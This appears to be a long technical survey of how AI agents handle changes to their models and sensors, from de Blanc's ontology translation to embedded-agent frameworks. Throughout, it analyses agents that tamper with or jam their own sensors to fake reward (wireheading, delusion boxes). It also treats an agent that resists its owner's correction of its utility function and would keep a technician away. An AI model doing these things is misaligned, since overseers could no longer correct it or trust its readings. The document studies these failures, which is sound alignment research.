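De Blanc leaves it to others to extend the method to agents whose sensors and motors are replaced. His corridor example is small enough to work through that case in full.

Suppose that when the agent discovers the fifth cell, it also gets a new sensor that sends red at the left end, blue at the right end and amber in between. Nobody tells the agent what the colours mean. It can learn from experience which colour goes with which state of its new model, and this gives it a matrix *A*₁, but the rows now stand for red, amber and blue, while the rows of *A*₀φ stand for "left end", "neither" and "right end". The two matrices are the same size, so a program could compare them without an error, but it would match red with "left end" only if someone happened to list the colours in that order. With four colours, the sizes would differ and the program would stop with an error.

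To compare the matrices properly, the agent needs a map between the alphabets. Let σ map old symbols to new ones and τ map new symbols to old ones, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. The last two terms of the total become D(*A*₁ ‖ σ*A*₀φ) and D(*A*₀ ‖ τ*A*₁φ⁻¹). If the technician knows what the new sensor measures, she can supply the maps. The function *g* that turned thermometer readings into in-band readings in the cold store was such a τ.

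If nobody supplies them, the agent can drop the sensor terms and match the models by their movements alone, because it still knows which motor symbol is "left" and which is "right". In both models, enough moves left bring the agent to the left end from anywhere, and further moves left keep it there, so the agent can use the motor labels to tell the ends apart. A translation that swapped the ends would treat new cell 1 as the old right end and wrongly predict that a move left takes the agent away from it.

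They do not determine exactly which cells count as the goal. Without the sensor terms, φ can send new cells 4 and 5 both to the old right end, and new cells 1, 2 and 3 to the old cells with the same numbers. Let φ⁻¹ send old cell 3 to new cells 3 and 4 with probabilities ¾ and ¼, and the old right end to new cells 4 and 5 with probability ½ each. The total penalty is then 5.02, lower than the 6.79 of the tidied published maps, and cells 4 and 5 both have utility 1. Merging the two leftmost cells instead gives the same penalty, but then only cell 5 has utility 1. An agent that keeps moving right gets full utility either way, but one that loses utility with each move might stop in cell 4.

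The agent can recover some of the lost precision by requiring each colour to match exactly one old symbol. Pairing red with "left end" and blue with "right end" fits the known directions and leaves amber for "neither". The agent then faces de Blanc's original problem again.

### New sensors and new motors

Suppose someone replaces the motors too. The agent has two new actions, P and Q, and knows from experience that one moves it towards the red end and the other towards the blue end. It doesn't know which corresponds to its old "left".

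The corridor is symmetric, so every translation has a mirror image. The mirror image reverses the order of the five new cells in φ and φ⁻¹, swaps the old symbols matched with the actions P and Q, and swaps those matched with the colours red and blue. Every prediction is as accurate as before, so the total penalty is exactly the same. But a goal that gave the cells values of (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) now gives them (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the agent goes to the wrong end. An agent that gave the two translations equal weight would value the cells at (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) and would have no preference between the ends.

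| Old symbols the agent can still identify | Examples of equally good translations (utility of cells 1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Actions and observations | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1) |
| Actions only | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Neither | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) or (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

More data cannot help, because everything the agent could learn about the new corridor fits both translations. A single label would break the tie, such as a technician mentioning that blue means the right end or that P moves left. A physical difference between the ends would also break it, provided that the old model already included that difference. For example, if moves away from the left end sometimes fail in the old model because the floor is slippery, the agent could look for the slippery end.

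De Blanc wanted φ to depend on the structure of the models, not the names of their states. This is sensible for hidden states, whose names are arbitrary, but when the structure is symmetric, only the sensor and motor symbols can break the symmetry. In his example, φ could match left and right in the old model to left and right in the new one only because of those symbols.

### Shared observations in later work

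In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when a translation between models is guaranteed to exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same environment and make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but each explains those quantities with their own hidden variables. Alice wants to be sure that her hidden variable Λ is a function of Bob's hidden variables, whatever they are, as long as they fully explain the relation between X₁ and X₂.

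She can be sure of this exactly when Λ meets two conditions. X₁ and X₂ must be independent once Λ is known, and Λ must be recoverable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The second condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable. A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent, and the standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give no information about those of a distant one. De Blanc's agent with the temperature goal might therefore find temperature again in its quantum model, even if it could not find atoms.

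The theorem requires both agents to predict the same observables, so it doesn't cover a change of sensors, though recoverability helps with some changes. If the air in the cold store is well mixed and the owner has two accurate thermometers, either one is enough to determine the temperature, and the goal remains usable if the other is lost. The agent can also learn what a new instrument's symbols mean by comparing them with the remaining thermometer's readings, but not if the owner replaces all the instruments at once.

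In *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, Demski (2025) asks what a learner should take from a model that is roughly right but wrong in detail, such as the picture of electrons orbiting a nucleus like planets. He suggests that the learner treat the simple model's outputs as weak evidence and limit their total influence, so that it doesn't copy the model's mistakes. He treats the broader problem as unsolved, writing that progress on this question "sounds like progress on the problem of ontological crisis". His two models may describe the world quite differently, but they share a set of events about the data, so his setting also keeps the observations in common.

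### Does an agent ever abandon its ontology?

A commenter on LessWrong objected that this kind of agent would never have an ontological crisis. If the designers specify an agent's prior and utility function in the same ontology, the agent cannot leave that ontology, since it has no hypotheses outside it. Surprising observations will either make it more and more confused or lead it to model them in the old terms. Its utility function still applies unchanged, although it may no longer match reality as the designers intended.

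The corridor shows both possibilities. Suppose that the agent can only believe in corridors of four cells, where a move may fail at random. Walking from the left end to the right end should take three moves, but it always takes four. The agent's best explanation is that each move succeeds with probability ¾, which gives a crossing of exactly four moves a probability of about 0.32. Ten such crossings in a row have a probability of about one in 100,000, but the agent still has no better explanation. If its prior also allows hidden mechanisms, it may decide that a device in the floor blocks one move in every crossing, which predicts the crossings perfectly. Under both hypotheses the agent still wants to stand at the right end and can still use its sensor to detect when it is there, so the outdated ontology does no harm.

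Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a worse outcome. Its agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms and wants to make as much diamond as possible, counting diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond in the universe that contains the computer. Its utility function assigns a value to every hypothesis it can consider, but the agent has no reason to make diamonds out of the carbon around it.

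The commenter is therefore right about how such an agent would behave, but the designers still have a problem. In the terms used for the cold store, de Blanc's agent has a goal with a missing value, while AIXI-atomic has a goal whose meaning has changed, which is harder to notice. De Blanc's paper offers a partial answer. He expects that in practice an agent would start with a probability distribution over many ontologies. Before switching it on, the programmers would write the utility function for one ontology and use the method to translate it to all the others. The agent could then move between ontologies without a crisis, as long as the programmers had included the one it needed.

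Arbital calls attaching an old goal to a new model "utility rebinding" and says nobody has even a candidate formula for it, though De Blanc's total is arguably a candidate for small finite models. A commenter on the Arbital page thought the whole problem came from writing the goal directly into a fixed ontology. In the commenter's view, an agent that had learned from its perceptions what a word like "programmer" refers to could use the same procedure to work out the word's meaning under a new physical theory. This is a good reply when only the theory changes, but it is weaker when the sensors change, because the procedure starts from perceptions.

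AIXI-atomic would have trouble with new sensors too. As Arbital describes it, the agent has a fixed function from each simulated universe to the webcam data it should receive. Suppose its webcam is replaced with one that sends colours in a different order, with red where blue used to be. If the function does not allow for the change, the agent has to explain the new images as what the old webcam would have sent, perhaps by supposing that someone has repainted the room or altered the lights. If the new webcam sends symbols that the function never produces, every hypothesis gives them probability zero, so the agent cannot model them in its old ontology at all. To prepare for new sensors, programmers would have to extend de Blanc's list of ontologies to models with other alphabets and supply a σ and a τ for each. Stuart Armstrong's later work on refinements addresses cases where a new model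 leaves several reasonable ways to extend the old goal.

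## Agents that can alter their own observations, 2011 to 2016

In the cases so far, a technician, an owner or a fault changed the sensor, and the agent had to cope with the result. An agent that can act on the hardware around it may also change its own sensors, and its utility function then determines which changes it seeks. Ring and Orseau introduced a simple model of this situation in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011).

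They divide the environment into two parts. An inner environment produces an observation *o*ₑ, which passes through a device called the delusion box on its way to the agent. The box applies a function *d*, so the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*o*ₑ)

The agent writes *d* itself, since each of its actions consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first, *d* leaves every observation unchanged. Making *d* constant turns a working sensor into a stuck one. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have this structure, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be fairly confident that the box exists. The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out rewards.

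### Which agents would use the box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. The reward-seeking agent adds up rewards between 0 and 1 over a fixed number of steps, and it can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P(DB) per step, since the reward is 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

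P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the cold store's agent received its in-band reading as a reward, the threshold would be about 0.91 for an expected average reward of 0.9 and about 0.67 for an expected average of 0.5. Exploration can bring P(DB) arbitrarily close to 1, so any agent that expects less than a perfect reward will eventually cross its threshold. LessWrong's *Delusion Box* credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

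The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations meet some condition, and this utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose three observations are enough to meet the condition, but producing them without the box takes eight steps. Faking them with the box has an expected utility of at least P(DB)/8, and producing them without it has at most 1/256, so the agent will use the box if P(DB) exceeds 1/32.

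The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it can score perfectly by having the box always send the same symbol. It is also likely to discover the box before it understands the inner environment, because many possible environments contain a box, and the existence of a box therefore starts with a higher probability than any one of those environments.

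The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many of its hypotheses as possible. It learns nothing about the inner environment from the output of its own program, so once it knows that the box exists, using the box only hides evidence. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box, though it may try it occasionally. Their argument covers an ideal version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds the condition that the box cannot generate random symbols. If it could, its output might be as unpredictable as anything in the world.

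Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" with "arguments". Hibbard comments that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". The lack of complete proofs matters little for the reward seeker, because that argument needs only two simple bounds. The argument about the prediction seeker is looser, because its claim about what the agent will do is based on a rough count of prediction errors.

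The agents also differ in how much they can still observe accurately. The reward seeker only has to fake its reward and can leave its other observations intact, while the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to overwrite the observations themselves. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program unchanged. Such an agent would have good reason to maintain the sensors that warn it of danger, even while faking its reward.

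### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard drew his answer from his own motives. While he was writing, he could not see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He based that judgment on his mental model of the house.

His agent works in two steps. It infers a model *q* of its environment by looking for the program that best explains its history, with shorter programs given more weight. It then calculates

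*u*(*h*) = sum over *z* of P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

where *z* ranges over the sequences of hidden states that the model might have gone through, and *u*_q gives the utility of each one. This resembles the expected value of *W* in the debate about whether only inputs are available, except that Hibbard's agent uses the single most probable model, which may itself contain randomness. The designer also has to write the utility function before she knows what the model will contain. She therefore supplies a "specification", such as a description or a set of photographs, and the agent matches it to something in the model after a training period.

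In Hibbard's first example, the world has three hidden Boolean variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, which change at every step:

- *s* becomes true if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was true, and false otherwise. This rule holds with probability α = 0.99, and with probability 0.01 *s* takes the opposite value.
- *r* takes the previous value of *s*.
- *v* takes the previous value of *r*.

The agent's actions don't affect the environment variables *s*, *r* and *v*. One sensor shows *s*, another shows *v*, and none shows *r*. The agent has a switch that disconnects both sensors and lets it write their readings itself, which makes the switch a simple delusion box. At every step the agent also makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

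During training, the agent sees the pair of readings run through a seven-step cycle, with occasional disruptions. Two Boolean variables have only four joint values, so something else must store the position in the cycle. If the agent disconnects the sensors for a few steps and then reconnects them, the cycle has usually continued as if uninterrupted, so that storage must be outside the sensors. Hibbard argues that the true rules are the shortest explanation. His program tried all 1,458 candidates of the relevant form, and only the true rules, in two equivalent versions, reproduced the cycle.

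The agent now matches the specification to *r*, and its expected utility at each step is the probability that its guess about *r* is right. Hibbard states in Proposition 3 that the agent will not disconnect its sensors, because that would make its estimate of *r* less accurate and lower its expected utility.

The rules can be used to calculate how much accuracy the agent loses by disconnecting its sensors. With the sensors connected, it always guesses correctly, because *r* equals the previous value of *s*, which it has just seen. If it disconnects them for one step, its next guess has a 0.99 chance of being right. If it leaves them disconnected, disruptions it cannot see accumulate, and its accuracy falls to about 0.98 by the fourth step and 0.66 after a hundred, tending towards 0.5. Hibbard's book gives the figures as 0.99 with the sensors and 0.5 without. By his own rules the first should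 be 1, and the second is the long-run limit, but these differences don't change the agent's choice.

His second example comes closer to the cold store because the agent's utility depends on something it observes. A single sensor shows *s*, which is redrawn at random only every fourth step. The agent's utility is 1 if its previous guess equals *s*. It can guess correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. With the sensor disconnected, it averages 0.5. If its utility instead depended on whether the guess matched the *reading*, it could disconnect the sensor, write in its own guess and score 1.

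### Where the approach stops working

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. He adds that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write a specification. He thinks this problem is manageable for agents in the physical world, where designers know roughly what exists. One utility function he suggests is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and his health.

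Changing the sensors can cause this problem even in Hibbard's examples, because both of his specifications refer to what the sensors show. If an engineer adds a third sensor that displays *r* and the agent matches the specification again, it finds no unobserved variable. If the engineer instead removes the sensor for *v*, the agent finds two. The agent could keep the match it made after training, but Hibbard expects agents in the real world to go on learning, and says that the matches may then change. "John Smith is healthy" would be less affected by a change of sensors, provided that the agent could still recognise him through the new ones.

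Another limit is that the agent has a reason to keep its sensors connected only if there is some randomness. If α were 1, an agent that knew the rules and the current state could predict *r* for ever, so it would lose nothing by disconnecting them, though it would have no positive reason to block them either. Hibbard replies in the book that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so an agent in it always has something left to observe.

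The agent's model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair, to show that an agent with a bad model has simpler and more serious problems than self-delusion. A sensor change can cause this kind of problem. An agent that doesn't know its sensor is stuck has a bad model, and can form false beliefs even though it has no wish to deceive itself.

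### Agents that add to their sensors

Hibbard ends his discussion of self-modification by suggesting that an agent whose utility depends on how well it can estimate the world may want to improve its sensors as well as keep them working. Neither of his examples can demonstrate this, because the agent in the first already scores 1, and no sensor in the second could reveal a random draw before it happens.

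Hibbard's 2012 framework also has no place for a new sensor, because its set of observations, O, is fixed. In the book, he lets the set grow. Each step *i* has its own set Oᵢ, and an injection maps each symbol in Oᵢ₋₁ to a different symbol in Oᵢ. The agent can then rewrite its whole history using the current set.

But the agent still cannot work out in the usual way whether the extra symbols are worth having. The two value equations in the background section average over possible future observations in the current O, so they cannot represent what the agent would see through a sensor it doesn't yet have. Similarly, an agent with limited computing power cannot use that power to simulate what it would work out if it had more.

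Hibbard's agent calculates how much utility followed each of its past actions and uses these figures to train a model that predicts an action's value. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value. Its designers can force some improvements on it during training to give it examples to learn from. Hibbard compares this approach to chess programming, where engineers know how search depth affects playing strength and can therefore predict how good an improved program will be before they build it.

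Injections represent some sensor changes better than others. Adding a second in-band sensor to the cold store is easy to represent if each old reading becomes a pair whose second entry is "no sensor yet". Replacing the sensor with a thermometer is harder to represent. The old reading 1 meant 2, 3 or 4 °C, so it has no single counterpart among the new readings, and the agent has to keep it as an extra symbol. The scheme describes only growth in the set of symbols, so it doesn't cover a sensor that breaks down and supplies fewer. Learning from past improvements also relies on the next one resembling them.

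### What the cold-store agent would choose

The two kinds of utility function are easiest to tell apart when the cold store's agent can choose what happens to its sensor. Suppose the agent knows the sensor's state and, without useful readings, can run the compressor on a schedule that keeps the store in the band half the time. With the thermometer's readings, it can hold any temperature it chooses in 95% of steps.

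| Sensor and plan | Utility on observations | Utility on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Working in-band sensor | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sensor stuck at 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sensor stuck at 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Thermometer, store held at 1 °C | 0.95 | at most 0.05 |
| Thermometer, store held at 3 °C | at most 0.05 | at least 0.95 |

The world-based agent would give up to 0.4 to repair either fault. The observation-based agent would give up to 0.9 to repair a sensor stuck at 0, but nothing to repair one stuck at 1. It would also give up to 0.1 to jam a working sensor at 1, and would then have a reason to keep the technician away. Both agents would accept the thermometer, one to hold the store at 3 °C and the other to hold it at 1 °C.

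An agent that promptly repairs its sensor is therefore not necessarily one that cares about the food. If the owner tests it by jamming the sensor at 0, both agents will fix the fault. She learns more by jamming it at 1, when only the world-based agent has a reason to act. (Stuart Armstrong later proposed a way to detect when readings and the world have come apart like this.)

The world-based agent needs to know about the fault and has a reason to look for it. Suppose the sensor has a 10% chance of being stuck at 1, and an undetected fault would leave the store in the band half the time. A test followed by a free repair would raise the expected share of time in the band by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the agent should run the test if doing so lowers its expected utility by less than that. The observation-based agent would gain nothing from finding and repairing the fault.

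### Chess players and the state of the sensor

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) makes a similar comparison between two chess-playing agents. The first receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If it is intelligent enough, it can alter its reward sensor so that it always reads 1. The second has a utility function that assigns 1 to winning board positions and −1 to losing ones, so altering the sensor does not increase its utility. "Wireheading" refers to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains.

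A utility function that depends on the world can still give an agent an incentive to corrupt its sensor, because the sensor is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter split each state into an inner state, which includes the chessboard, and the condition of the sensor. They show that an agent has no incentive to corrupt the sensor if its utility depends only on the inner state. As a counterexample, they define a utility function on complete states that equals whatever the sensor would report. An agent that maximises this function will corrupt the sensor just as a reward seeker would. In the cold store, whether the temperature is between 2 and 4 °C depends only on the inner state, but whether the instrument on the wall shows 1 also depends on the condition of the sensor.

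A designer may not know how to write such a function, especially if she cannot interpret the agent's internal representation of the world, so Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that learns the function from rewards. Learning alone doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a lost game −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it 1. Both score a neutral position 0. If the agent considers losing on purpose and forcing its sensor to report 1, it treats that report as proof that losing is good, and so values the plan at 1.

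Their remedy is to allow an action only if, in every state it could lead to, the agent's sensor model and its beliefs about the utility function assign the same probability to each reward. Forcing the sensor to report 1 after a loss is not allowed, because the sensor model gives that reward probability 1 while the beliefs about utility give it only 1/3. Under this restriction, the agent values losing at −1/3 and prefers the neutral position.

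Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy model with five inner states and four sensor conditions: accurate, sign-reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The reward seeker always moved to a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could move only to states with an accurate sensor. To set up its beliefs about utility, the experimenters had to give it two states in which the sensor was known to be accurate.

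If the cold store's sensor breaks by itself and sticks at 1 while the agent is still unsure how good its situation is, the two probabilities disagree whatever the agent does with the compressor. The restriction may then allow only one action, repairing the sensor. If the agent cannot repair it, there may be no allowed action, but Everitt and Hutter simply assume that there is always at least one.

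### When an agent keeps its utility function

An agent that can rewrite its own program can also take a shortcut by changing its utility function instead of its sensor. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* describes a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

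Suppose a bug would let a game-playing agent install a new utility function. If the agent scores each future with the utility function it will have by then, installing the new function is its best option. If it uses its present function but assumes it will keep choosing moves the same way, it is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. It is safe only if it uses its present function and recognises that the new one would change its later moves. It then predicts that it would stop trying to win, which its present function scores badly, so it does not use the bug.

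The paper proves that every policy such an agent adopts will choose optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The proof assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, and that neither its beliefs about what it will observe nor its utilities depend on the modifications themselves. Hibbard had already proved a weaker result for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement.

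This protects the formula but not what the designer meant by it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* notes in a footnote that the result does not stop the agent from altering the percepts it feeds into the function. The cold store's agent could keep "the share of readings equal to 1" as its utility function while jamming its sensor.

The same protection makes mistakes hard to correct. According to the paper, an agent of this kind will resist if its designers try to change a badly specified utility function. Suppose the owner finds the store at 1 °C after the upgrade and wants to apply *u* to *g* of the readings, where *g* converts degrees back into the old in-band signal. The agent judges her proposal by its present utility function. It refuses because it can expect 0.95 by doing so, whereas if it accepted, it would hold the store at 3 °C and score at most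 0.05. An agent with a utility function on the temperature itself could also end up holding the store at 1 °C if nobody had told it about the thermometer. But the owner would only have to correct its beliefs about the sensor, and the agent would have good reason to accept the correction.

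## How embedded agent models represent a sensor, 2012 to 2022

Ring and Orseau's delusion box gave an agent one fixed place at which it could alter its observations. Their 2012 paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the fixed place and eventually the observations as well. It begins with an agent that exchanges actions and observations with its environment, then changes the agent's value equation in stages until the environment computes the agent too.

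### From a channel to a window

They start by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment, where other things can rewrite them. Let πₜ be the agent's policy at step *t*, meaning the program it is running together with its memory. The policy outputs a pair *a*, made up of an ordinary action and a proposal for the next policy. The environment returns a pair *o*, made up of an ordinary observation and the policy πₜ₊₁ that the agent will actually have. With *o*′ for the previous ordinary observation and *w* for the discount weight, the agent's value is

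*V*(πₜ, *h*) = sum over *a* of πₜ(*a* | *o*′) · sum over *o* of ρ(*o* | *ha*) · [*w* · *u*(*hao*) + *V*(πₜ₊₁, *hao*)]

A sensor reading can now reach the agent either as an observation or as a change to its memory. Since the environment can write any reading straight into memory, Orseau and Ring drop the separate observation. Let *h* now be the record of memory contents so far, ending with πₜ. The agent writes π′ into its memory space, and the environment turns this into π″:

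*V*(*h*) = sum over π′ of πₜ(π′) · sum over π″ of ρ(π″ | *h*π′) · [*w* · *u*(*h*π′π″) + *V*(*h*π′π″)]

In both equations, a separate machine with unlimited power still runs the agent's program. In the last stage the environment runs it, so a probability ρ′(π′ | *h*) takes the place of πₜ(π′). The environment now does both halves of each step, and Orseau and Ring merge them into one:

*V*(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = sum over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [*w* · *u*(π₁ … πₜ) + *V*(π₁ … πₜ)]

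The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest *V*(π₁) among programs up to some maximum length. The formula has no maximum over actions, because the only choice left is the programmers' choice of π₁.

The utility function now takes the sequence π₁ … πₜ, but after the start πₜ need not be a policy in the ordinary sense. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur as soon as they interact. They suggest treating πₜ as a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates, which could be all of it. In one of their examples, the environment is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and the utility is 1 while a certain pattern in the agent, its "heart", survives. In another, the utility is the number of live cells in the whole grid.

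For the cold store, the window could be the register that holds the latest reading, which effectively makes *u* an observation-based utility function, or the air around the food, which makes *u* world-based.

A second sensor by the door is then extra hardware that puts two digits in the agent's memory instead of one. A thermometer puts different digits there, and a broken sensor leaves an old one in place. Orseau and Ring point out that an agent of this kind can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors, which AIXI cannot do. The memory can also grow, because the length limit applies only to π₁. If the designer defines *u* on every possible sequence of memory contents, it has a value whatever the new hardware writes. This solves the problem of the missing value but not the problem of the changed meaning. If *u* rewards a register that contains 1, the thermometer still gives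 the agent a reason to hold the store at 1 °C.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objects that Orseau and Ring's formula needs a distribution ρ that already describes our beliefs about the environment. For a sensor such as a thermometer, ρ must already include everything about how it comes to write a 3 in a register. Orseau and Ring show where such knowledge would go in the formula, but not how an agent could acquire it.

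### Beliefs about the sensor

An embedded agent that learns has to work out how physical events produce its data. Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, calls a belief about this a bridge hypothesis. His imaginary agent, Cai, receives a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow signals and supposes that it lives on a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles. It treats each group of four colours as a report on the four adjacent tiles. On one hypothesis, black always appears as cyan, white as yellow and grey as magenta, and the tiles change according to fairly complicated rules. On another, the rules are much simpler, but a grey tile to the north appears as cyan. Both hypotheses fit the data so far but predict different colours in future.

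The cold store's agent faces the same choice between a complication in the world and a complication in the sensor. Suppose its usual cooling schedule gives the store a 90% chance of being in the band at each reading. After a technician's visit, the agent assigns probability 0.01 to a new sensor with the two symbols swapped, and 0.01 to a broken compressor, which would leave the store permanently too warm. After three readings of 0, the probabilities become 0.40 for the swapped sensor, 0.55 for the broken compressor and 0.05 for neither, if the readings are independent under each hypothesis. The agent can test for a swapped sensor by switching the compressor off for long enough to warm the store. The reading would then be 1 if the symbols were swapped, and would stay at 0 otherwise.

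A sensor change is an ordinary event that the agent can suspect, test for and learn about. If its goal is about temperature, it can then go back to keeping the food cold. But the discovery makes things worse if its goal is a high share of readings equal to 1, because the agent now knows it can raise that share by keeping the store out of the band.

A designer might prefer to give the agent a fixed rule linking the world to the agent's data, which Bensinger calls a bridge axiom. Arbital's AIXI-atomic has one, an unchangeable function from universes to webcam images. Bensinger argues that designers are never certain enough of such a rule to justify fixing it, particularly if the hardware is likely to change. But an agent that is free to believe any bridge, however complicated, could explain all its experience by supposing that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each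 atom to some complex experience. The agent therefore needs to penalise complexity in bridges as well as in physical laws, and nobody has settled how to weigh one against the other.

The follow-up post, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), warns that a scheme for bridge hypotheses might work well in one kind of brain yet fail to predict the new experiences that come from extending the visual cortex onto new hardware. An added sensor could cause this difficulty if it delivers a kind of data for which the agent has no bridges. To handle a lost sensor, the discussion under the post suggests that a complete bridge hypothesis should also specify which physical states produce no data. An agent can check such a belief only if it has other working sensors.

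Soares looks for a formal measure of how well an embedded agent learns, and asks whether it should reward an agent for building new sensors. The standard measure for a non-embedded predictor adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what it then observed. Suppose a sensor in the middle of the store gives a good reading with probability 0.9, and the agent assigns it that probability. The agent's expected loss, the negative of that sum, is 0.325 per step. Adding a sensor by the door with completely unpredictable readings raises the loss by 0.693, to 1.018. The agent knows at least as much about the store as before, but its loss is about three times as large, so it would score better by refusing the sensor.

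Soares is blunter about goals in a section headed "Goals Cannot Be Specified in Terms of Observation". He gives the example of an agent that gets rewards only when smiling human faces appear in its video input. A capable agent would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. He argues that better cameras would not solve the problem, because the agent achieves the real goal only if that is the easiest way to produce the right input. The heading is a little too strong, because a utility function on whole histories can give no credit for faces that appear after the agent has put up a photograph. But the designer would have to foresee every such trick, as with sensor changes, which supports Soares's conclusion that a measure of success has to account for outcomes as well as inputs.

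Soares also cites an experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to design an oscillating circuit. The program produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares uses this to show that designers cannot foresee every shortcut to a reward. The radio was also an added sensor that nobody had installed, and a model with a fixed list of input channels could not represent it.

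Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has to find her sensors in the world, so an observation-based goal is harder to state for her than for Alexei, whose screen is given as part of the problem. For Emmy, "observation" refers to something in the world, as "atom" does, and a better model may contain nothing that quite matches it. A goal about observations can therefore also lead to an ontological crisis, and de Blanc's remark that percepts avoid the problem holds only for agents like Alexei.

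Demski and Garrabrant add that a large environment might contain copies of the agent, in which case the agent would no longer have a well-defined input channel. If the cold store's owner installs a standby controller that runs the same program on a different sensor, a goal about "my readings" could refer to the readings from either sensor.

### A boundary with an explicit sensor map

In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) keep the boundary between agent and environment but describe everything that crosses it. Their model has four sets (environmental states, observations, internal states and actions) connected by four maps. *Observe* gives the probability of each observation in each environmental state, *orient* turns an observation into a new internal state, *decide* picks an action, and *execute* gives the action's effect on the environment. A utility function can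 be defined over any of the four sets, so they can distinguish an agent that values observations from one that values its own internal states.

*Observe* is the sensor map *s* with noise allowed. Xu and Hubinger list changes to this map, such as upgrading a camera, cleaning its lens or acquiring a periscope, among the ways an agent can become more capable. But their model has a single *observe* map, which no action can replace. A modeller can work around this by making the camera's condition part of the environmental state, so that the same map gives different observations before and after an upgrade. The set of observations is fixed, so it must then contain the new camera's symbols from the start. A dead sensor is easier to model, since *observe* can return the same symbol, or an empty one, in every state.

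Xu and Hubinger also consider an agent that gets its utility function from what it observes. They say that such an agent is stable under changes to *observe* if it derives the function from the observation itself, but not if it derives the function from the environment state it infers from the observation. The owner does not always want stability. Suppose the agent reads its target temperature from a dial that the owner has set to 3 °C. She replaces the dial with one that sends the same setting in whole degrees Fahrenheit, so the agent now receives 37. An agent that uses the observation directly lets the store warm towards 37 °C. An agent that infers the dial's actual setting, and knows about the replacement, keeps the store at about 3 °C.

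Another of their proposals is a utility function that depends on the agent's model of the world. Their example is Alice, who has preferences about three-dimensional states and then discovers that the world has four dimensions. Her old utility function produces a type error. If she held those preferences only on condition that the world has three dimensions, she could switch to others. Applying this to *observe* would give the cold store's agent a list: with the in-band sensor, score readings of 1, and with the thermometer, score readings of 2, 3 and 4. This works for every sensor on the list, but the owner would still have to choose a scoring rule for the pair of sensors in the middle and by the door before adding it.

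### An agent that looks for its own program

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel remove the boundary and try to do without bridge hypotheses. Their hypotheses describe the world from a bird's-eye view that gives no special status to any camera or memory cell. Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the agent knows its own source code and searches the hypothetical world for places where that code is running. The agent expects to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

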